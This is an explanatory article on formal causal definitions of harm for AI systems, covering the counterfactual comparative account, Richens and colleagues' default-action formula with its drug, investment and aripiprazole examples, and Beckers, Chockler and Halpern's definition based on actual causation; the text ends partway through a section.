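# Formal causal definitions of harm for AI systems and their counterexamples

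## Harm as being made worse off, and the tools for stating it exactly

Harm is a basic notion in ethics and law, but the following rules all use it without defining it. The Hippocratic Oath commits doctors to doing no harm. John Stuart Mill held that a society may coerce a member only to prevent harm to others. A claimant in negligence must establish that a significant harm occurred.

A formal causal definition of harm takes a causal model, which describes part of the world in equations, and gives a rule for working out from the model whether an action harmed a person and, in some versions, by how much. Two groups published the main proposals in 2022. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what a default action would have led to. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, ask whether an action caused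 an outcome worse than a default level of well-being. Both proposals draw on an older idea from philosophy, that to harm people is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### The counterfactual comparative account

Philosophers call this idea the counterfactual comparative account of harm, or CCA. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a version in which an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of the event. The closest world is the imagined one most like ours, apart from lacking the event. A vaccination that hurts for a second is bad for a child in one respect, which philosophers call pro tanto harm, but it isn't harmful overall because the child is better off for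 having had it.

Even writers who reject the CCA tend to begin from it. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls it probably the most widely held account. De Villiers-Botha (2017) reports in *Harm* that the philosopher Ben Bradley thinks it both the most plausible account available and fatally flawed. Part of its appeal is its breadth. It does not specify what well-being consists in, so a hedonist and someone who cares about satisfied desires can both use it, and it applies equally to a broken leg, a lost pension and a ruined reputation. It also does not require that anyone be responsible for the harm. Hanna cites Bradley's remark that a falling boulder harms the person underneath in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it.

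The CCA also yields degrees of harm, since the gap between the two levels of well-being can be large or small. It seems to explain why harm matters to the person who suffers it, because the gap is a loss in her own well-being, which she has reason to avoid. Bradley wanted any account of harm to explain this importance, and Unruh adopts the same requirement in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*. Whether the CCA meets it is disputed. Carlson argues that the account is incompatible with the relevance of harm to prudence and morality.

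One could instead compare a person with how she was before the event. But if a drug halves the speed of a patient's decline from a progressive illness, she is still worse off than she was last year, and hardly anyone would say the drug harmed her. Unruh nevertheless defends the before-and-after comparison as part of a hybrid view, on which harms include both losses of well-being and some states that are simply bad to be in.

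Showing that an act is harmful under the CCA does not settle whether it was wrong. Hanna thinks that judging how much a harm matters morally may require further theories, such as theories of rights or desert. Some critics consider this a defect, but it is more of a convenience for anyone who wants a machine to calculate harm, because a program can compute the size of a loss before anyone has settled who is to blame.

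In 2012 Bradley wrote, in a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with "other more well-behaved notions". His two main concerns were preemption and omission. In cases of preemption, one event causes a bad outcome that a second event would otherwise have caused, so the first event leaves the victim no worse off. In cases of omission, a person who merely keeps a present he had meant to give away counts as harming the intended recipient.

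Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, answers both and lists three more:

- A surgeon's cut seems to harm a patient even when the operation leaves her better off.
- A choice that determines who will be born cannot make the resulting person worse off than she would otherwise have been, since she would not otherwise have existed. This is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem.
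- A single injury may depend on a long string of earlier events, and the CCA seems to count every one of them as a harm.

Klocksiem replies that what we count as "otherwise" shifts with context, as it does for counterfactuals generally. The dispute has continued. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, argue that the CCA and its main causal rival are both mistaken. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the comparison but revises which alternatives it includes.

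### Why computer scientists wanted a definition

People act on a rough, unwritten understanding of harm. Beckers and colleagues argue that automated systems have no such understanding, so they need to be given a definition. In one of their cases, a system that reads brain scans and decides whether to recommend surgery misses an operable tumour. The patient dies, and the family and the hospital disagree about whether the patient was harmed. The argument dates from 2022 and fits scan readers and car controllers better than it fits language models, which can discuss harm at length. But a court or regulator can't check a decision against such a discussion.

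Richens and colleagues started from the objectives of learning algorithms. An algorithm that maximises survival time, for example, takes into account what happens to patients but not why. They wanted a definition they could use to determine whether an agent's action caused harm and how much, to estimate the harm from an action before anyone takes it, and to weigh that harm against the expected benefit.

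Legislation was another reason to define harm. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, and noted that the Commission had recorded a request from stakeholders for a definition. The European Union adopted the Act in June 2024 without one. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines dozens of terms, from "AI system" to "downstream provider", but not "harm", even though other definitions depend on it. "Risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. "Serious incident" includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, along with deaths, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The amendments of July 2026, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rewrote the definition of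 "safety component" and added two categories of company to the list, but did not add a definition of harm.

The AI Act's operative articles nevertheless rely on the word "harm". In the amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 5 bans manipulative systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", and Article 6 exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they pose no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Some of the wording is explicitly counterfactual. The ban on manipulation concerns decisions that people "would not have otherwise taken", and police who want to identify people by live biometric scanning must consider the harm that would follow if they did not use the system.

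A recital in the preamble to the EU AI Act lists physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, whether material or immaterial. Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, reports that the Commission's guidelines describe significant harm as "nuanced and context dependent". A reader can learn from this which kinds of loss count, but not what an outcome must be worse than to be a loss.

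### A causal model, worked through

The CCA is hard to calculate with because it relies on the idea of the "closest possible world". Two people can disagree about which imagined world most resembles ours, and the account includes no procedure for settling the matter. Both 2022 proposals replace this idea with a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, equations for how each variable depends on others, and background factors that the model does not explain. Once someone has written the equations, anyone can calculate what would have happened under a different action, though people can still disagree about whether the equations are right.

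An example from Richens and colleagues is small enough to work through in full. A disease kills half of the people who go without treatment. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, whose disease runs its course. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Suppose also that a computer program recommends a treatment and the doctor follows the recommendation. Three variables are enough:

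- R is the program's recommendation: none, gentle or harsh.
- A is the treatment the patient gets. Its equation is A = R.
- Y is the outcome, 1 if the patient lives and 0 if she dies.

The background factors are whatever leads the program to its recommendation, and three facts about the patient. D is 1 if she would survive the disease unaided, which is true of half of all patients. C is 1 if the gentle drug would cure her, true of 60%. T is 1 if she can tolerate the harsh drug, true of 80%. In this version the three facts are independent of one another. The equation for Y then has three cases:

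- If A = none, Y = D.
- If A = gentle, Y = 1 when D = 1 or C = 1, and otherwise Y = 0.
- If A = harsh, Y = T.

A patient on the gentle drug dies only if the drug fails and the disease is of the fatal sort, which happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases. Both drugs therefore save 80% of patients. All the randomness comes from the background factors. Once their values are set, the equations determine everything else, and the percentages reflect the doctor's ignorance about which kind of patient she is treating.

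An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. The standard notation is do(A = none). To carry it out, one replaces the equation A = R with A = none and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening on the treatment can change only the variables that depend on it, so R keeps its value. The program still recommended the harsh drug, but the doctor withheld it. Y now equals D, so half of the patients live.

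We can use an intervention of this kind to predict what will happen to a patient we know nothing about yet, whereas a counterfactual concerns a particular patient whose outcome we already know. For example, we might want to know whether a woman who received the gentle drug and died would have lived without it. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps.

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. A patient on the gentle drug dies only when D = 0 and C = 0, so both were 0 in her case.
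2. Change the action. Replace A = R with A = none, and keep the values of D and C from the first step.
3. Recompute the outcome. Y = D = 0, so she would have died anyway.

Before her death, her chance of surviving untreated was one half under the model. Her death on the gentle drug lowers that chance to zero, because it shows which kind of patient she was. A death on the harsh drug shows that T = 0 but gives no information about D, because Y does not depend on D when A = harsh. A patient who dies on the harsh drug would therefore have lived without treatment with probability one half.

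An outcome has but-for dependence on an action if the outcome would have been different had the action been different. If the alternative is no treatment, deaths on the gentle drug never depend on the drug in this sense, but about half of the deaths on the harsh drug do. Statisticians measure this with the probability of necessity, which Richens and colleagues use to introduce counterfactuals. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred, and it is 0 for deaths on the gentle drug and ½ for deaths on the harsh one. An action can cause an outcome without but-for dependence if a second cause would otherwise have produced the same outcome, so Beckers and colleagues use a wider notion, actual causation.

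To define harm in terms of dependence, the model also needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person affected. Here survival can be 1 and death 0, though a finer model could include side effects or years of life. The utilities express the patient's preferences. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent choosing the treatment may have a different goal or not know what the patient wants. Under the CCA, the action harmed the patient if her utility would have been higher without it, and the size of the harm is the difference between the two utilities.

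### What outcome statistics leave open

The two drugs have the same survival rate and, on these utilities, the same expected utility of 0.8. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour the gentle one. The reason shows up when one sorts patients by what would happen to them with the drug and without any treatment:

| Patient's fate | Gentle drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with or without the drug | 50% | 40% |
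| Lives only with the drug | 30% | 40% |
| Lives only without the drug | 0% | 10% |
| Dies with or without the drug | 20% | 10% |

The harsh drug kills one patient in ten who would otherwise have lived. It offsets these deaths by saving more of the patients whom the disease would have killed.

No trial can fill in the rows of this table, because nobody ever sees the same patient both with and without the drug. A randomised trial gives the drug to some patients and withholds it from others, so it yields only sums of rows. In this case, 80% survive on the drug (the top two rows) and 50% survive without it (the first and third rows). Both columns give these sums, and enrolling more patients would only measure them more precisely. A researcher who had only these two figures could work out that at most 20% of all patients would die on the drug but live without it, since only 20% die on it. The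 true share could be anything from zero to 20%.

Narrowing the range requires knowing the mechanism, for instance that when the drugs fail, the gentle one is inert and the harsh one is poisonous. Richens and colleagues assume for their main results that the causal model is known and that no hidden factor influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Where the model is unknown, they give upper bounds on the harm instead. A harm figure is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. A well-understood drug may come close to meeting these assumptions, but nobody has such a model for many of the decisions people hand to software.

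Even a correct model doesn't determine which alternative to compare an action with, so its user has to choose. All the comparisons above are between a drug and no treatment, but the CCA specifies only that the doctor does not give the harsh drug, and she could instead have given the gentle drug or no treatment. According to the equations, a patient who died on the harsh drug would have had a 50% chance of living with no treatment and an 80% chance on the gentle drug.

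## Harm as a loss compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues make the alternative an explicit input. Calculating harm under their definition requires a causal model, a utility function for the person affected, and a default action to compare with. The natural default is a placebo for a medicine and the standard clinical policy for a negligent medical decision. The default can vary with circumstances, such as a patient's history, and the definition includes no rule for choosing it.

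### The formula

Let a be the actual action and ā the default. The context x covers everything relevant that the action cannot affect, such as the patient's medical history, and y is the outcome. U(a, x, y) is the person's utility, which may depend on the action as well as the outcome, since a treatment can be unpleasant in itself. Y(ā) is the outcome that the default would have led to. The harm of the action is then:

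h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced, and becomes an integral when outcomes vary continuously. The formula for benefit swaps the two utilities:

b(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y′)}

The probability in both formulas is counterfactual, computed by the same three steps as before, with the default as the new action. The second factor is the loss (or gain) in utility, with negative values set to zero.

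Suppose treatment leaves a patient with a lasting disability (utility 0.6). Given what happened, she would have been equally likely, according to the model, to recover fully (utility 1) or die (utility 0) without treatment. She has lost 0.4 compared with full recovery and gained 0.6 compared with death, so the harm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the benefit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the formula did not replace negative values with zero, the loss and the gain would combine into a net gain of 0.1, which would hide the possibility that the treatment prevented a full recovery.

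Both quantities describe a case whose outcome is already known. The expected harm of an action not yet taken is the average of h over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that the definition can also be used to measure harm from events that no agent chose, such as a falling boulder. For cases where a second cause would have produced the same outcome anyway, they add a path-specific version, which holds some causal paths at their actual state.

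### The two drugs, calculated

Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment. Expected harm is then the share of patients who die on the drug but would have lived without it, which is 0 for the gentle drug and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the harsh one. Expected benefit is the share who live only because of the drug, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the gentle drug and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the harsh one.

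Richens and colleagues attribute the deaths on the harsh drug to an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The drug's expected harm of 0.1 depends on their assumption that the allergy is independent of whether the patient would have recovered untreated. Without independence, the expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If the disease would have killed all the allergic patients anyway, the harsh drug would have an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, the same as the gentle drug, whose figures do not depend on who is allergic. If all the allergic patients would have recovered untreated, perhaps because a strong immune system both fights the infection and overreacts to the drug, the harm would be 0.2 and the benefit 0.5.

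### Trading harm against benefit

Wherever the allergic patients fall, the harsh drug's benefit minus its harm comes to 0.3, which is also the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues generalises this to any action, default and utility function:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

Here E is the expected value. The left side is the gain in expected utility from choosing the action over the default, and the right side is expected benefit minus expected harm. The two sides are equal because max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} always equals u − v, where u is the person's actual utility and v is the utility she would have had under the default. Averaging u − v over all patients gives the average of u minus the average of v. A trial can estimate both averages, so it can measure the net gain even though it cannot separate the benefit from the harm.

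It follows that an agent which maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm in a specific sense. If one action has 0.1 more expected harm than another and also 0.1 more expected benefit, the agent ranks them equally. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility function, and call the result the harm-penalized utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. At any positive λ it accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of expected benefit. A negative λ would describe an agent that gives up utility in order to cause harm. For the two drugs the figures are:

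| | No treatment | Gentle drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Harm-penalized utility, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Harm-penalized utility, λ = 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent with any positive harm aversion chooses the gentle drug, as doctors do. But the bottom row shows that if the hospital runs out of the gentle drug, an agent with a harm aversion of 4 leaves its patients untreated, and half of them die instead of a fifth. The agent stops using the harsh drug once λ exceeds 3, because that drug has four units of benefit for each unit of harm. Some people would endorse withholding it because they think a doctor must not kill some patients to save more. But the formula doesn't determine how large λ should be, and setting it high as a precaution leads to more deaths when only the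 harsh drug is available.

### The investment assistant

Harm aversion is easy to confuse with ordinary caution about risk. Richens and colleagues separate them with an example in which Alice has put $80 into the stock market. Her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She hands the investment over to an AI assistant, which can do one of three things:

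- It can multiply the investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K as well.
- It can make a clever trade that Alice did not know about, adding $10 to her return whatever the market does.
- It can cancel the investment and give her the $80 back.

The default is to leave the investment as it is. Measured against that, the main options compare as follows:

| Option | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
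|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | about $158 |
| Clever trade | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | about $51 |

Multiplying the investment harms Alice whenever the return is negative, which happens about 16% of the time. If she would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead. Cancelling harms her whenever the market would have returned more than $80.

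An agent that maximises expected return multiplies by K = 20. A standard risk-averse agent from portfolio theory maximises expected return minus a multiple of its variance. As its risk aversion rises, it lowers K until, at an aversion of about 0.0031, K reaches 1.6 and the agent switches straight to cancelling. It never makes the clever trade, however risk-averse it is, although the trade leaves Alice $10 better off in every case. The trade doesn't change the variance of her return, and the agent penalises that variance in full even though it comes from the market and would exist without the trade.

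The harm-averse agent maximises the expected return minus λ times the expected harm. Its penalty depends only on the difference from the default, so the trade incurs no penalty. The agent never cancels or shrinks the investment. It makes the trade if λ is above about 11.9 and multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is lower.

An agent with a harm aversion of 10 counts each expected dollar of harm eleven times, yet it still exposes Alice to a one-in-six chance of losing money on twenty times her original stake, because the expected benefit outweighs even the inflated harm. Richens and colleagues use the example to show that risk aversion cannot replace harm aversion, but it also shows the reverse. Someone who can't afford to lose $2,000 needs an assistant that is averse to both risk and harm, or one that uses a utility function in which large losses weigh more than their dollar value.

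### Objectives computed from outcomes alone

A designer could get the right behaviour in any one of these examples without counterfactuals, by adding a bonus for the clever trade or an extra penalty for deaths on the harsh drug. Richens and colleagues argue, with supporting theorems, that such fixes fail when the environment changes.

The theorems concern what Richens and colleagues call factual objectives. A factual objective assigns a score J(a, x, y) to each combination of action, context and outcome, and the agent maximises the average score. Anyone can estimate that average from records of what agents did and what followed, without a causal model. Examples include expected utility, cost functions, the rewards used in reinforcement learning, and reward models trained on human feedback. Richens and colleagues write that all standard machine learning algorithms use factual objectives.

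On this account, an action is strictly harmful if some other available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Giving the harsh drug is strictly harmful when the gentle one is available. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action. Maximising survival is a strictly harmful objective because both drugs have an 80% survival rate, so an agent that maximises only survival could give the harsh one.

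The harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful if λ is positive (Theorem 2). This follows almost directly from the definitions. If another action had at least as much utility and less harm, it would have a higher harm-penalized utility, and the agent would have chosen it.

Theorem 3 concerns agents that maximise the person's own utility. It requires the default and one other action to have overlapping utilities, meaning that neither is guaranteed to turn out better than the other. Under that condition, the way outcomes come about can change so that maximising utility becomes strictly harmful. The proof constructs such a change. In a simple example, half of all patients survive untreated and half survive on a new drug, and whether a patient would survive on the drug is independent of whether they would survive without it. A quarter of patients would then die on the drug but live without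 it, and another quarter the reverse. Giving the drug and withholding it both have an expected utility of 0.5. But giving the drug has an expected harm of 0.25, while withholding it has none, because withholding is the default and no outcome is worse than itself. An agent that maximises utility may still give the drug, which causes harm without increasing expected utility.

This result depends on the tie. A utility maximiser always chooses an action with the highest expected utility, so it can take a strictly harmful action only when another action has exactly the same expected utility. Exact ties are rare in practice. Near-ties are more common, and they matter too, because a utility maximiser will accept a great deal of harm for a tiny gain in utility. That choice isn't strictly harmful under the definition, but an agent with any substantial harm aversion would refuse it.

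Theorem 4 extends the conclusion from utility to every factual objective, provided that the default and two other actions all have overlapping utilities. In the two-drug example, suppose the disease mutates and the drugs swap effects. The gentle drug now cures 80% of patients and poisons the rest, while the harsh one cures 60% and does nothing to the others. Each still saves 80% of patients. A doctor must give one of the drugs and chooses by a score J, which depends only on the drug and whether the patient lives. Because each drug's survival rate is unchanged, its average score is too, and the doctor makes the same choice as before. To avoid strict harm, J would have had to rank the gentle drug higher before the mutation and lower after it, which is impossible. An extra penalty for deaths on the harsh drug would have given the right answer at first, but would now lead the doctor to give every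 patient the more dangerous drug. Retraining on new data would not help, because the new data look the same as the old.

The theorem applies however detailed the description of outcomes is. A score that included the cause of death would reflect the swap, since a post-mortem can distinguish poisoning from disease. But any such richer score will fail under some further change.

Richens and colleagues describe these results as having "profound consequences" for training safe agents by standard methods. They give the example of an AI assistant that manages Alice's health and learns from her feedback and her clinicians'. The assistant seems safe and goes into wide use, but in some altered environment its best policy is needlessly harmful, however long it trains there. This follows from Theorem 4, which shows only that such an environment exists. The theorem doesn't establish how likely anyone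 is to encounter one or how much harm would result. Richens and colleagues constructed the environments in their proofs so that expected utilities match exactly and chances of survival are correlated as the argument requires.

The proof of Theorem 4 also restricts the agent to particular pairs of options, as the example restricted the doctor to two drugs. If the default is always available, the theorem does not hold for a trivial score that rewards only the default. An agent with that score always takes the default, so it does neither harm nor good in this sense.

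A deeper limitation is that the theorems presuppose their definition of harm. Both before and after the mutation, each drug saves the same number of people. Someone who thinks only this number matters will say the doctor made no mistake, and the proofs don't address that view. They show that an agent can't reliably avoid counterfactual harm without counterfactual information, but not that it should avoid such harm. The case for avoiding it rests on examples like the two drugs, where most people share the doctors' preference.

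Switching to the harm-penalized utility does not supply the missing information either. Theorem 2 assumes an agent with the correct causal model. If a harm-averse agent still had the old model after the mutation, it would keep prescribing the gentle drug, just like the agent with the factual objective, and no amount of survival data would correct it. It would need to learn from pharmacology, or some other source, that the drug had started to poison people. An agent with only survival rates can fall back on the upper bound for harm, but that is 20% for both drugs and gives it no reason to prefer either. The advantage of the harm-penalized utility is that an agent could use a corrected model as soon as it had one, whereas a designer with a factual objective would have to rewrite the score.

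### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues applied the method to real data on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Their model comes from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which presents a way of pooling trial results and illustrates it with five trials of the drug in schizoaffective patients. The trials measured improvement on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which scores 30 items from 1 to 7. The average improvement over placebo peaked at 10.40 points (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 13.30) at a dose of 19.32 mg a day.

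The model predicts the improvement y at a daily dose of a milligrams:

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

The function f is a smooth curve that is close to zero at low doses and rises more steeply at higher ones. The coefficient θ₁ has a mean of 0.937 and a variance of 0.03, and θ₂ has a mean of −1.156 and a variance of 0.10. Because θ₂ is negative on average, the second term increasingly offsets the first as the dose goes up. At 19.3 mg, f(a) is about 6.65, so the average gain is 0.937 × 19.3 − 1.156 × 6.65, or 10.4 points. The last term, ε, is noise that would have been the same at any dose.

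Richens and colleagues take the improvement itself as the utility and a dose of zero as the default. The noise then cancels out, because it affects the actual outcome and the counterfactual one equally. What remains is a gain with a known average and a normal spread, and harm is the part of that spread where the drug does worse than nothing. They derive an exact formula for its expected value. If m is the average gain over the default and s is its standard deviation, the formula is equivalent to:

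E[h] = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−m/s) is the area under the curve more than m/s standard deviations below its centre. Raising the dose increases both m and s. Close to the most effective dose, m barely grows while s keeps rising, so the last few milligrams add a good deal of harm and very little improvement.

An agent with no harm aversion chooses 19.3 mg a day, and one with a harm aversion of 100 chooses 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues consider a harm aversion this high appropriate because medical treatments need a large ratio of benefit to harm. They also found that lowering the dose below the most effective one can halve the expected harm while giving up 0.2% of the improvement, or remove 90% of the harm while giving up 2%. By their formula, the 90% reduction requires a dose of roughly 16.3 mg.

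These are large percentages of a very small quantity. With the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points, compared with an average gain of 10.4. The drug does worse than no treatment only if the gain falls more than 2.6 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 0.4%. This is why an aversion of 100 changes the dose by only two milligrams, whereas an aversion of 3 was enough to rule out the harsh drug. The expected harm is also very sensitive to the standard deviation, because it depends on the far tail of the distribution. If the standard deviation were a fifth larger, the expected harm would be more than four times as great. Richens and colleagues calculated their standard deviation by treating the two coefficients as independent "for simplicity".

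Crippa and Orsini fitted their curve to the average results of each trial, so the coefficients capture differences between studies but not between patients. The 0.4% is therefore closer to the chance that a whole study population, rather than a particular patient, would do worse on the drug than off it. An estimate of harm to individuals would have to include differences between patients, which might well be larger than those between studies and cannot be determined from trial averages.

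The utility function also leaves out side effects, which are the usual reason to limit a dose. Crippa and Orsini considered side effects when they looked for doses that achieve most of the maximum effect, and estimated that 10.43 mg a day achieves 80% of it. The harm-averse agent chooses a dose well above that because the only harm in its model is a failure to improve.

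## Harm as causing an outcome below a default level

Beckers and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is a level of well-being instead of an action. They presented their definition at NeurIPS in 2022 and expanded it in *Minds and Machines* in 2024. It drops the requirement that the outcome would have been different without the action, so an action can harm a person who would have ended up just as badly off anyway, provided that the action caused the outcome. The definition therefore needs an exact definition of causation. Beckers and colleagues point out that earlier causal accounts of harm used the word "cause" without defining it formally.

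### Actual causation

Actual causation concerns particular cases, such as whether David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer, rather than whether smoking causes cancer in general. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause of the shattering. We still want to say that her throw broke the bottle.

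The model has five variables, each either 1 or 0:

- ST and BT are 1 if Suzy and Billy throw. Both do.
- SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle. Its equation is SH = ST.
- BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle, which requires that he throws and that Suzy's rock has not hit it already.
- BS is 1 if the bottle shatters, which happens if SH = 1 or BH = 1.

In the actual case, BH is 0 and every other variable is 1. If we set ST to 0 and recompute, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But if we also hold BH at its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw doesn't pass the same test, because if we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

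The variables held in this way are called the contingency. Halpern and Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition let a contingency include values that the variables never had, such as Billy not throwing, so it needed an extra clause to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause. They strengthened the clause in 2005 after a counterexample, and other writers then found more counterexamples. Halpern's 2015 version allows only actual values, which makes the extra clause unnecessary. His reason is that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we point to the fact that her rock actually hit it and his did not.

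Beckers and colleagues use the 2015 version in a contrastive form, which names an alternative to both the cause and the effect. Let x be the actual action and o the actual outcome, and let x′ and o′ be alternatives to them. Then X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than O = o′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and O = o both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W such that, if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value, the outcome would have been o′, which differs from o.
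- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2 by itself.

When the set W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 matters only when the proposed cause combines several events, so any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause. If someone drops a lit cigarette and sneezes, and a fire starts, dropping the cigarette satisfies the first two conditions on its own, so AC3 excludes the sneeze from the cause.

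Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the Halpern-Pearl definition as perhaps the most prominent today, but lists limitations that come from tying it to causal models. These models can express only fairly simple counterfactuals and don't allow backtracking, which means reasoning from a changed event to what must have been different beforehand.

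Beckers and colleagues concede that actual causation is "not yet a fully solved problem". In their example, an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot a suspected enemy. One soldier will obey, while the other is a spy who will do the opposite, so the man dies either way. Suppose the officer gives the order and the loyal soldier shoots. If we hold fixed that the spy did not shoot, then without the order nobody would have shot, so the order caused the death. If the officer instead stays silent and the spy shoots, we can hold fixed that the loyal soldier did not shoot, and the same reasoning implies that the officer's silence caused the death. This second conclusion is much harder to accept. A common remedy is to add norms to the definition of causation, since ordering a killing breaks a norm in a way that staying silent does not. Beckers and colleagues leave the problem aside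 because it is not specific to harm, but under their definition the silent officer would still count as harming the man.

### The conditions for harm

Beckers and colleagues add a single outcome variable O, a utility function u with values from 0 to 1, and a default utility d to a causal model. The utilities usually represent the affected person's preferences, but there are exceptions, such as using a parent's view of what is good for a child who wants ice cream. The default can vary with context, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it.

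An action X = x with outcome o harms a person if there are an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ such that:

- **H1.** The actual outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- **H2.** X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than O = o′, and the person would have been better off with o′: u(o) < u(o′).

The action *strictly* harms the person if a further condition holds:

- **H3.** The alternative would not in fact have led to something worse: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome of x′ when we hold nothing fixed.

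The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022; expanded in 2026) applies this approach to the gentle and harsh drugs. Suppose a patient died on the gentle drug but could have tolerated the harsh one, and the default is the utility of being cured. H1 holds because she died, H2 holds because the harsh drug would have saved her, and H3 also holds. The choice of the gentle drug therefore harmed her, whereas under the default-action definition, with no treatment as the default, the gentle drug never harms anyone. If she could not have tolerated the harsh drug either, she would have died whatever the doctor did, so no alternative satisfies H2 and the doctor did not harm her.

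H2 and H3 may concern different outcomes, because only o′ can depend on a contingency. Harm and strict harm differ only if o′ is better than the actual outcome and o″ is worse, as when a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a more serious crash. This requires at least three possible outcomes and a cause that fails the but-for test for o′. Beckers and colleagues think such cases are rare, and they leave H3 out of their later work to keep it simple.

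Beckers and colleagues also describe a case in which a parent must choose which of two children will live. The parent saves the first child. Choosing differently would have saved the second child instead, an equally bad outcome, so there is no harm under the counterfactual comparative account. But if we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch the choice, both children live. They conclude that the choice strictly harmed the parent.

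This result is odd because nothing the parent could have done would have saved both children. It also depends on treating the first child's survival as a variable separate from O. Elsewhere, Beckers and colleagues deliberately put every part of the outcome into O, so that nobody can intervene on one part alone. If they did so here, the contingency would be unavailable and the choice would not count as harmful.

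The CCA, as Beckers and colleagues translate it into causal models, differs from their definition mainly in having no default and in using but-for dependence, which never holds other variables fixed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes a framework for making AI systems reliable, repeats H1 and H2 to write harm into a safety specification. It describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility in a situation, which is narrower than what Beckers and colleagues require.

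### Why the definition needs both a contrast and a default

Dropping the comparison in H2 gives a simpler definition, on which an action harms a person if it causes an outcome below the default. Beckers and colleagues reject this definition because the default is sometimes unattainable. For some diseases, surgery can provide only temporary relief. If the default is a healthy life, a successful operation causes an outcome below it, but no better outcome was possible for the patient, so it seems wrong to say that the surgeon harmed her.

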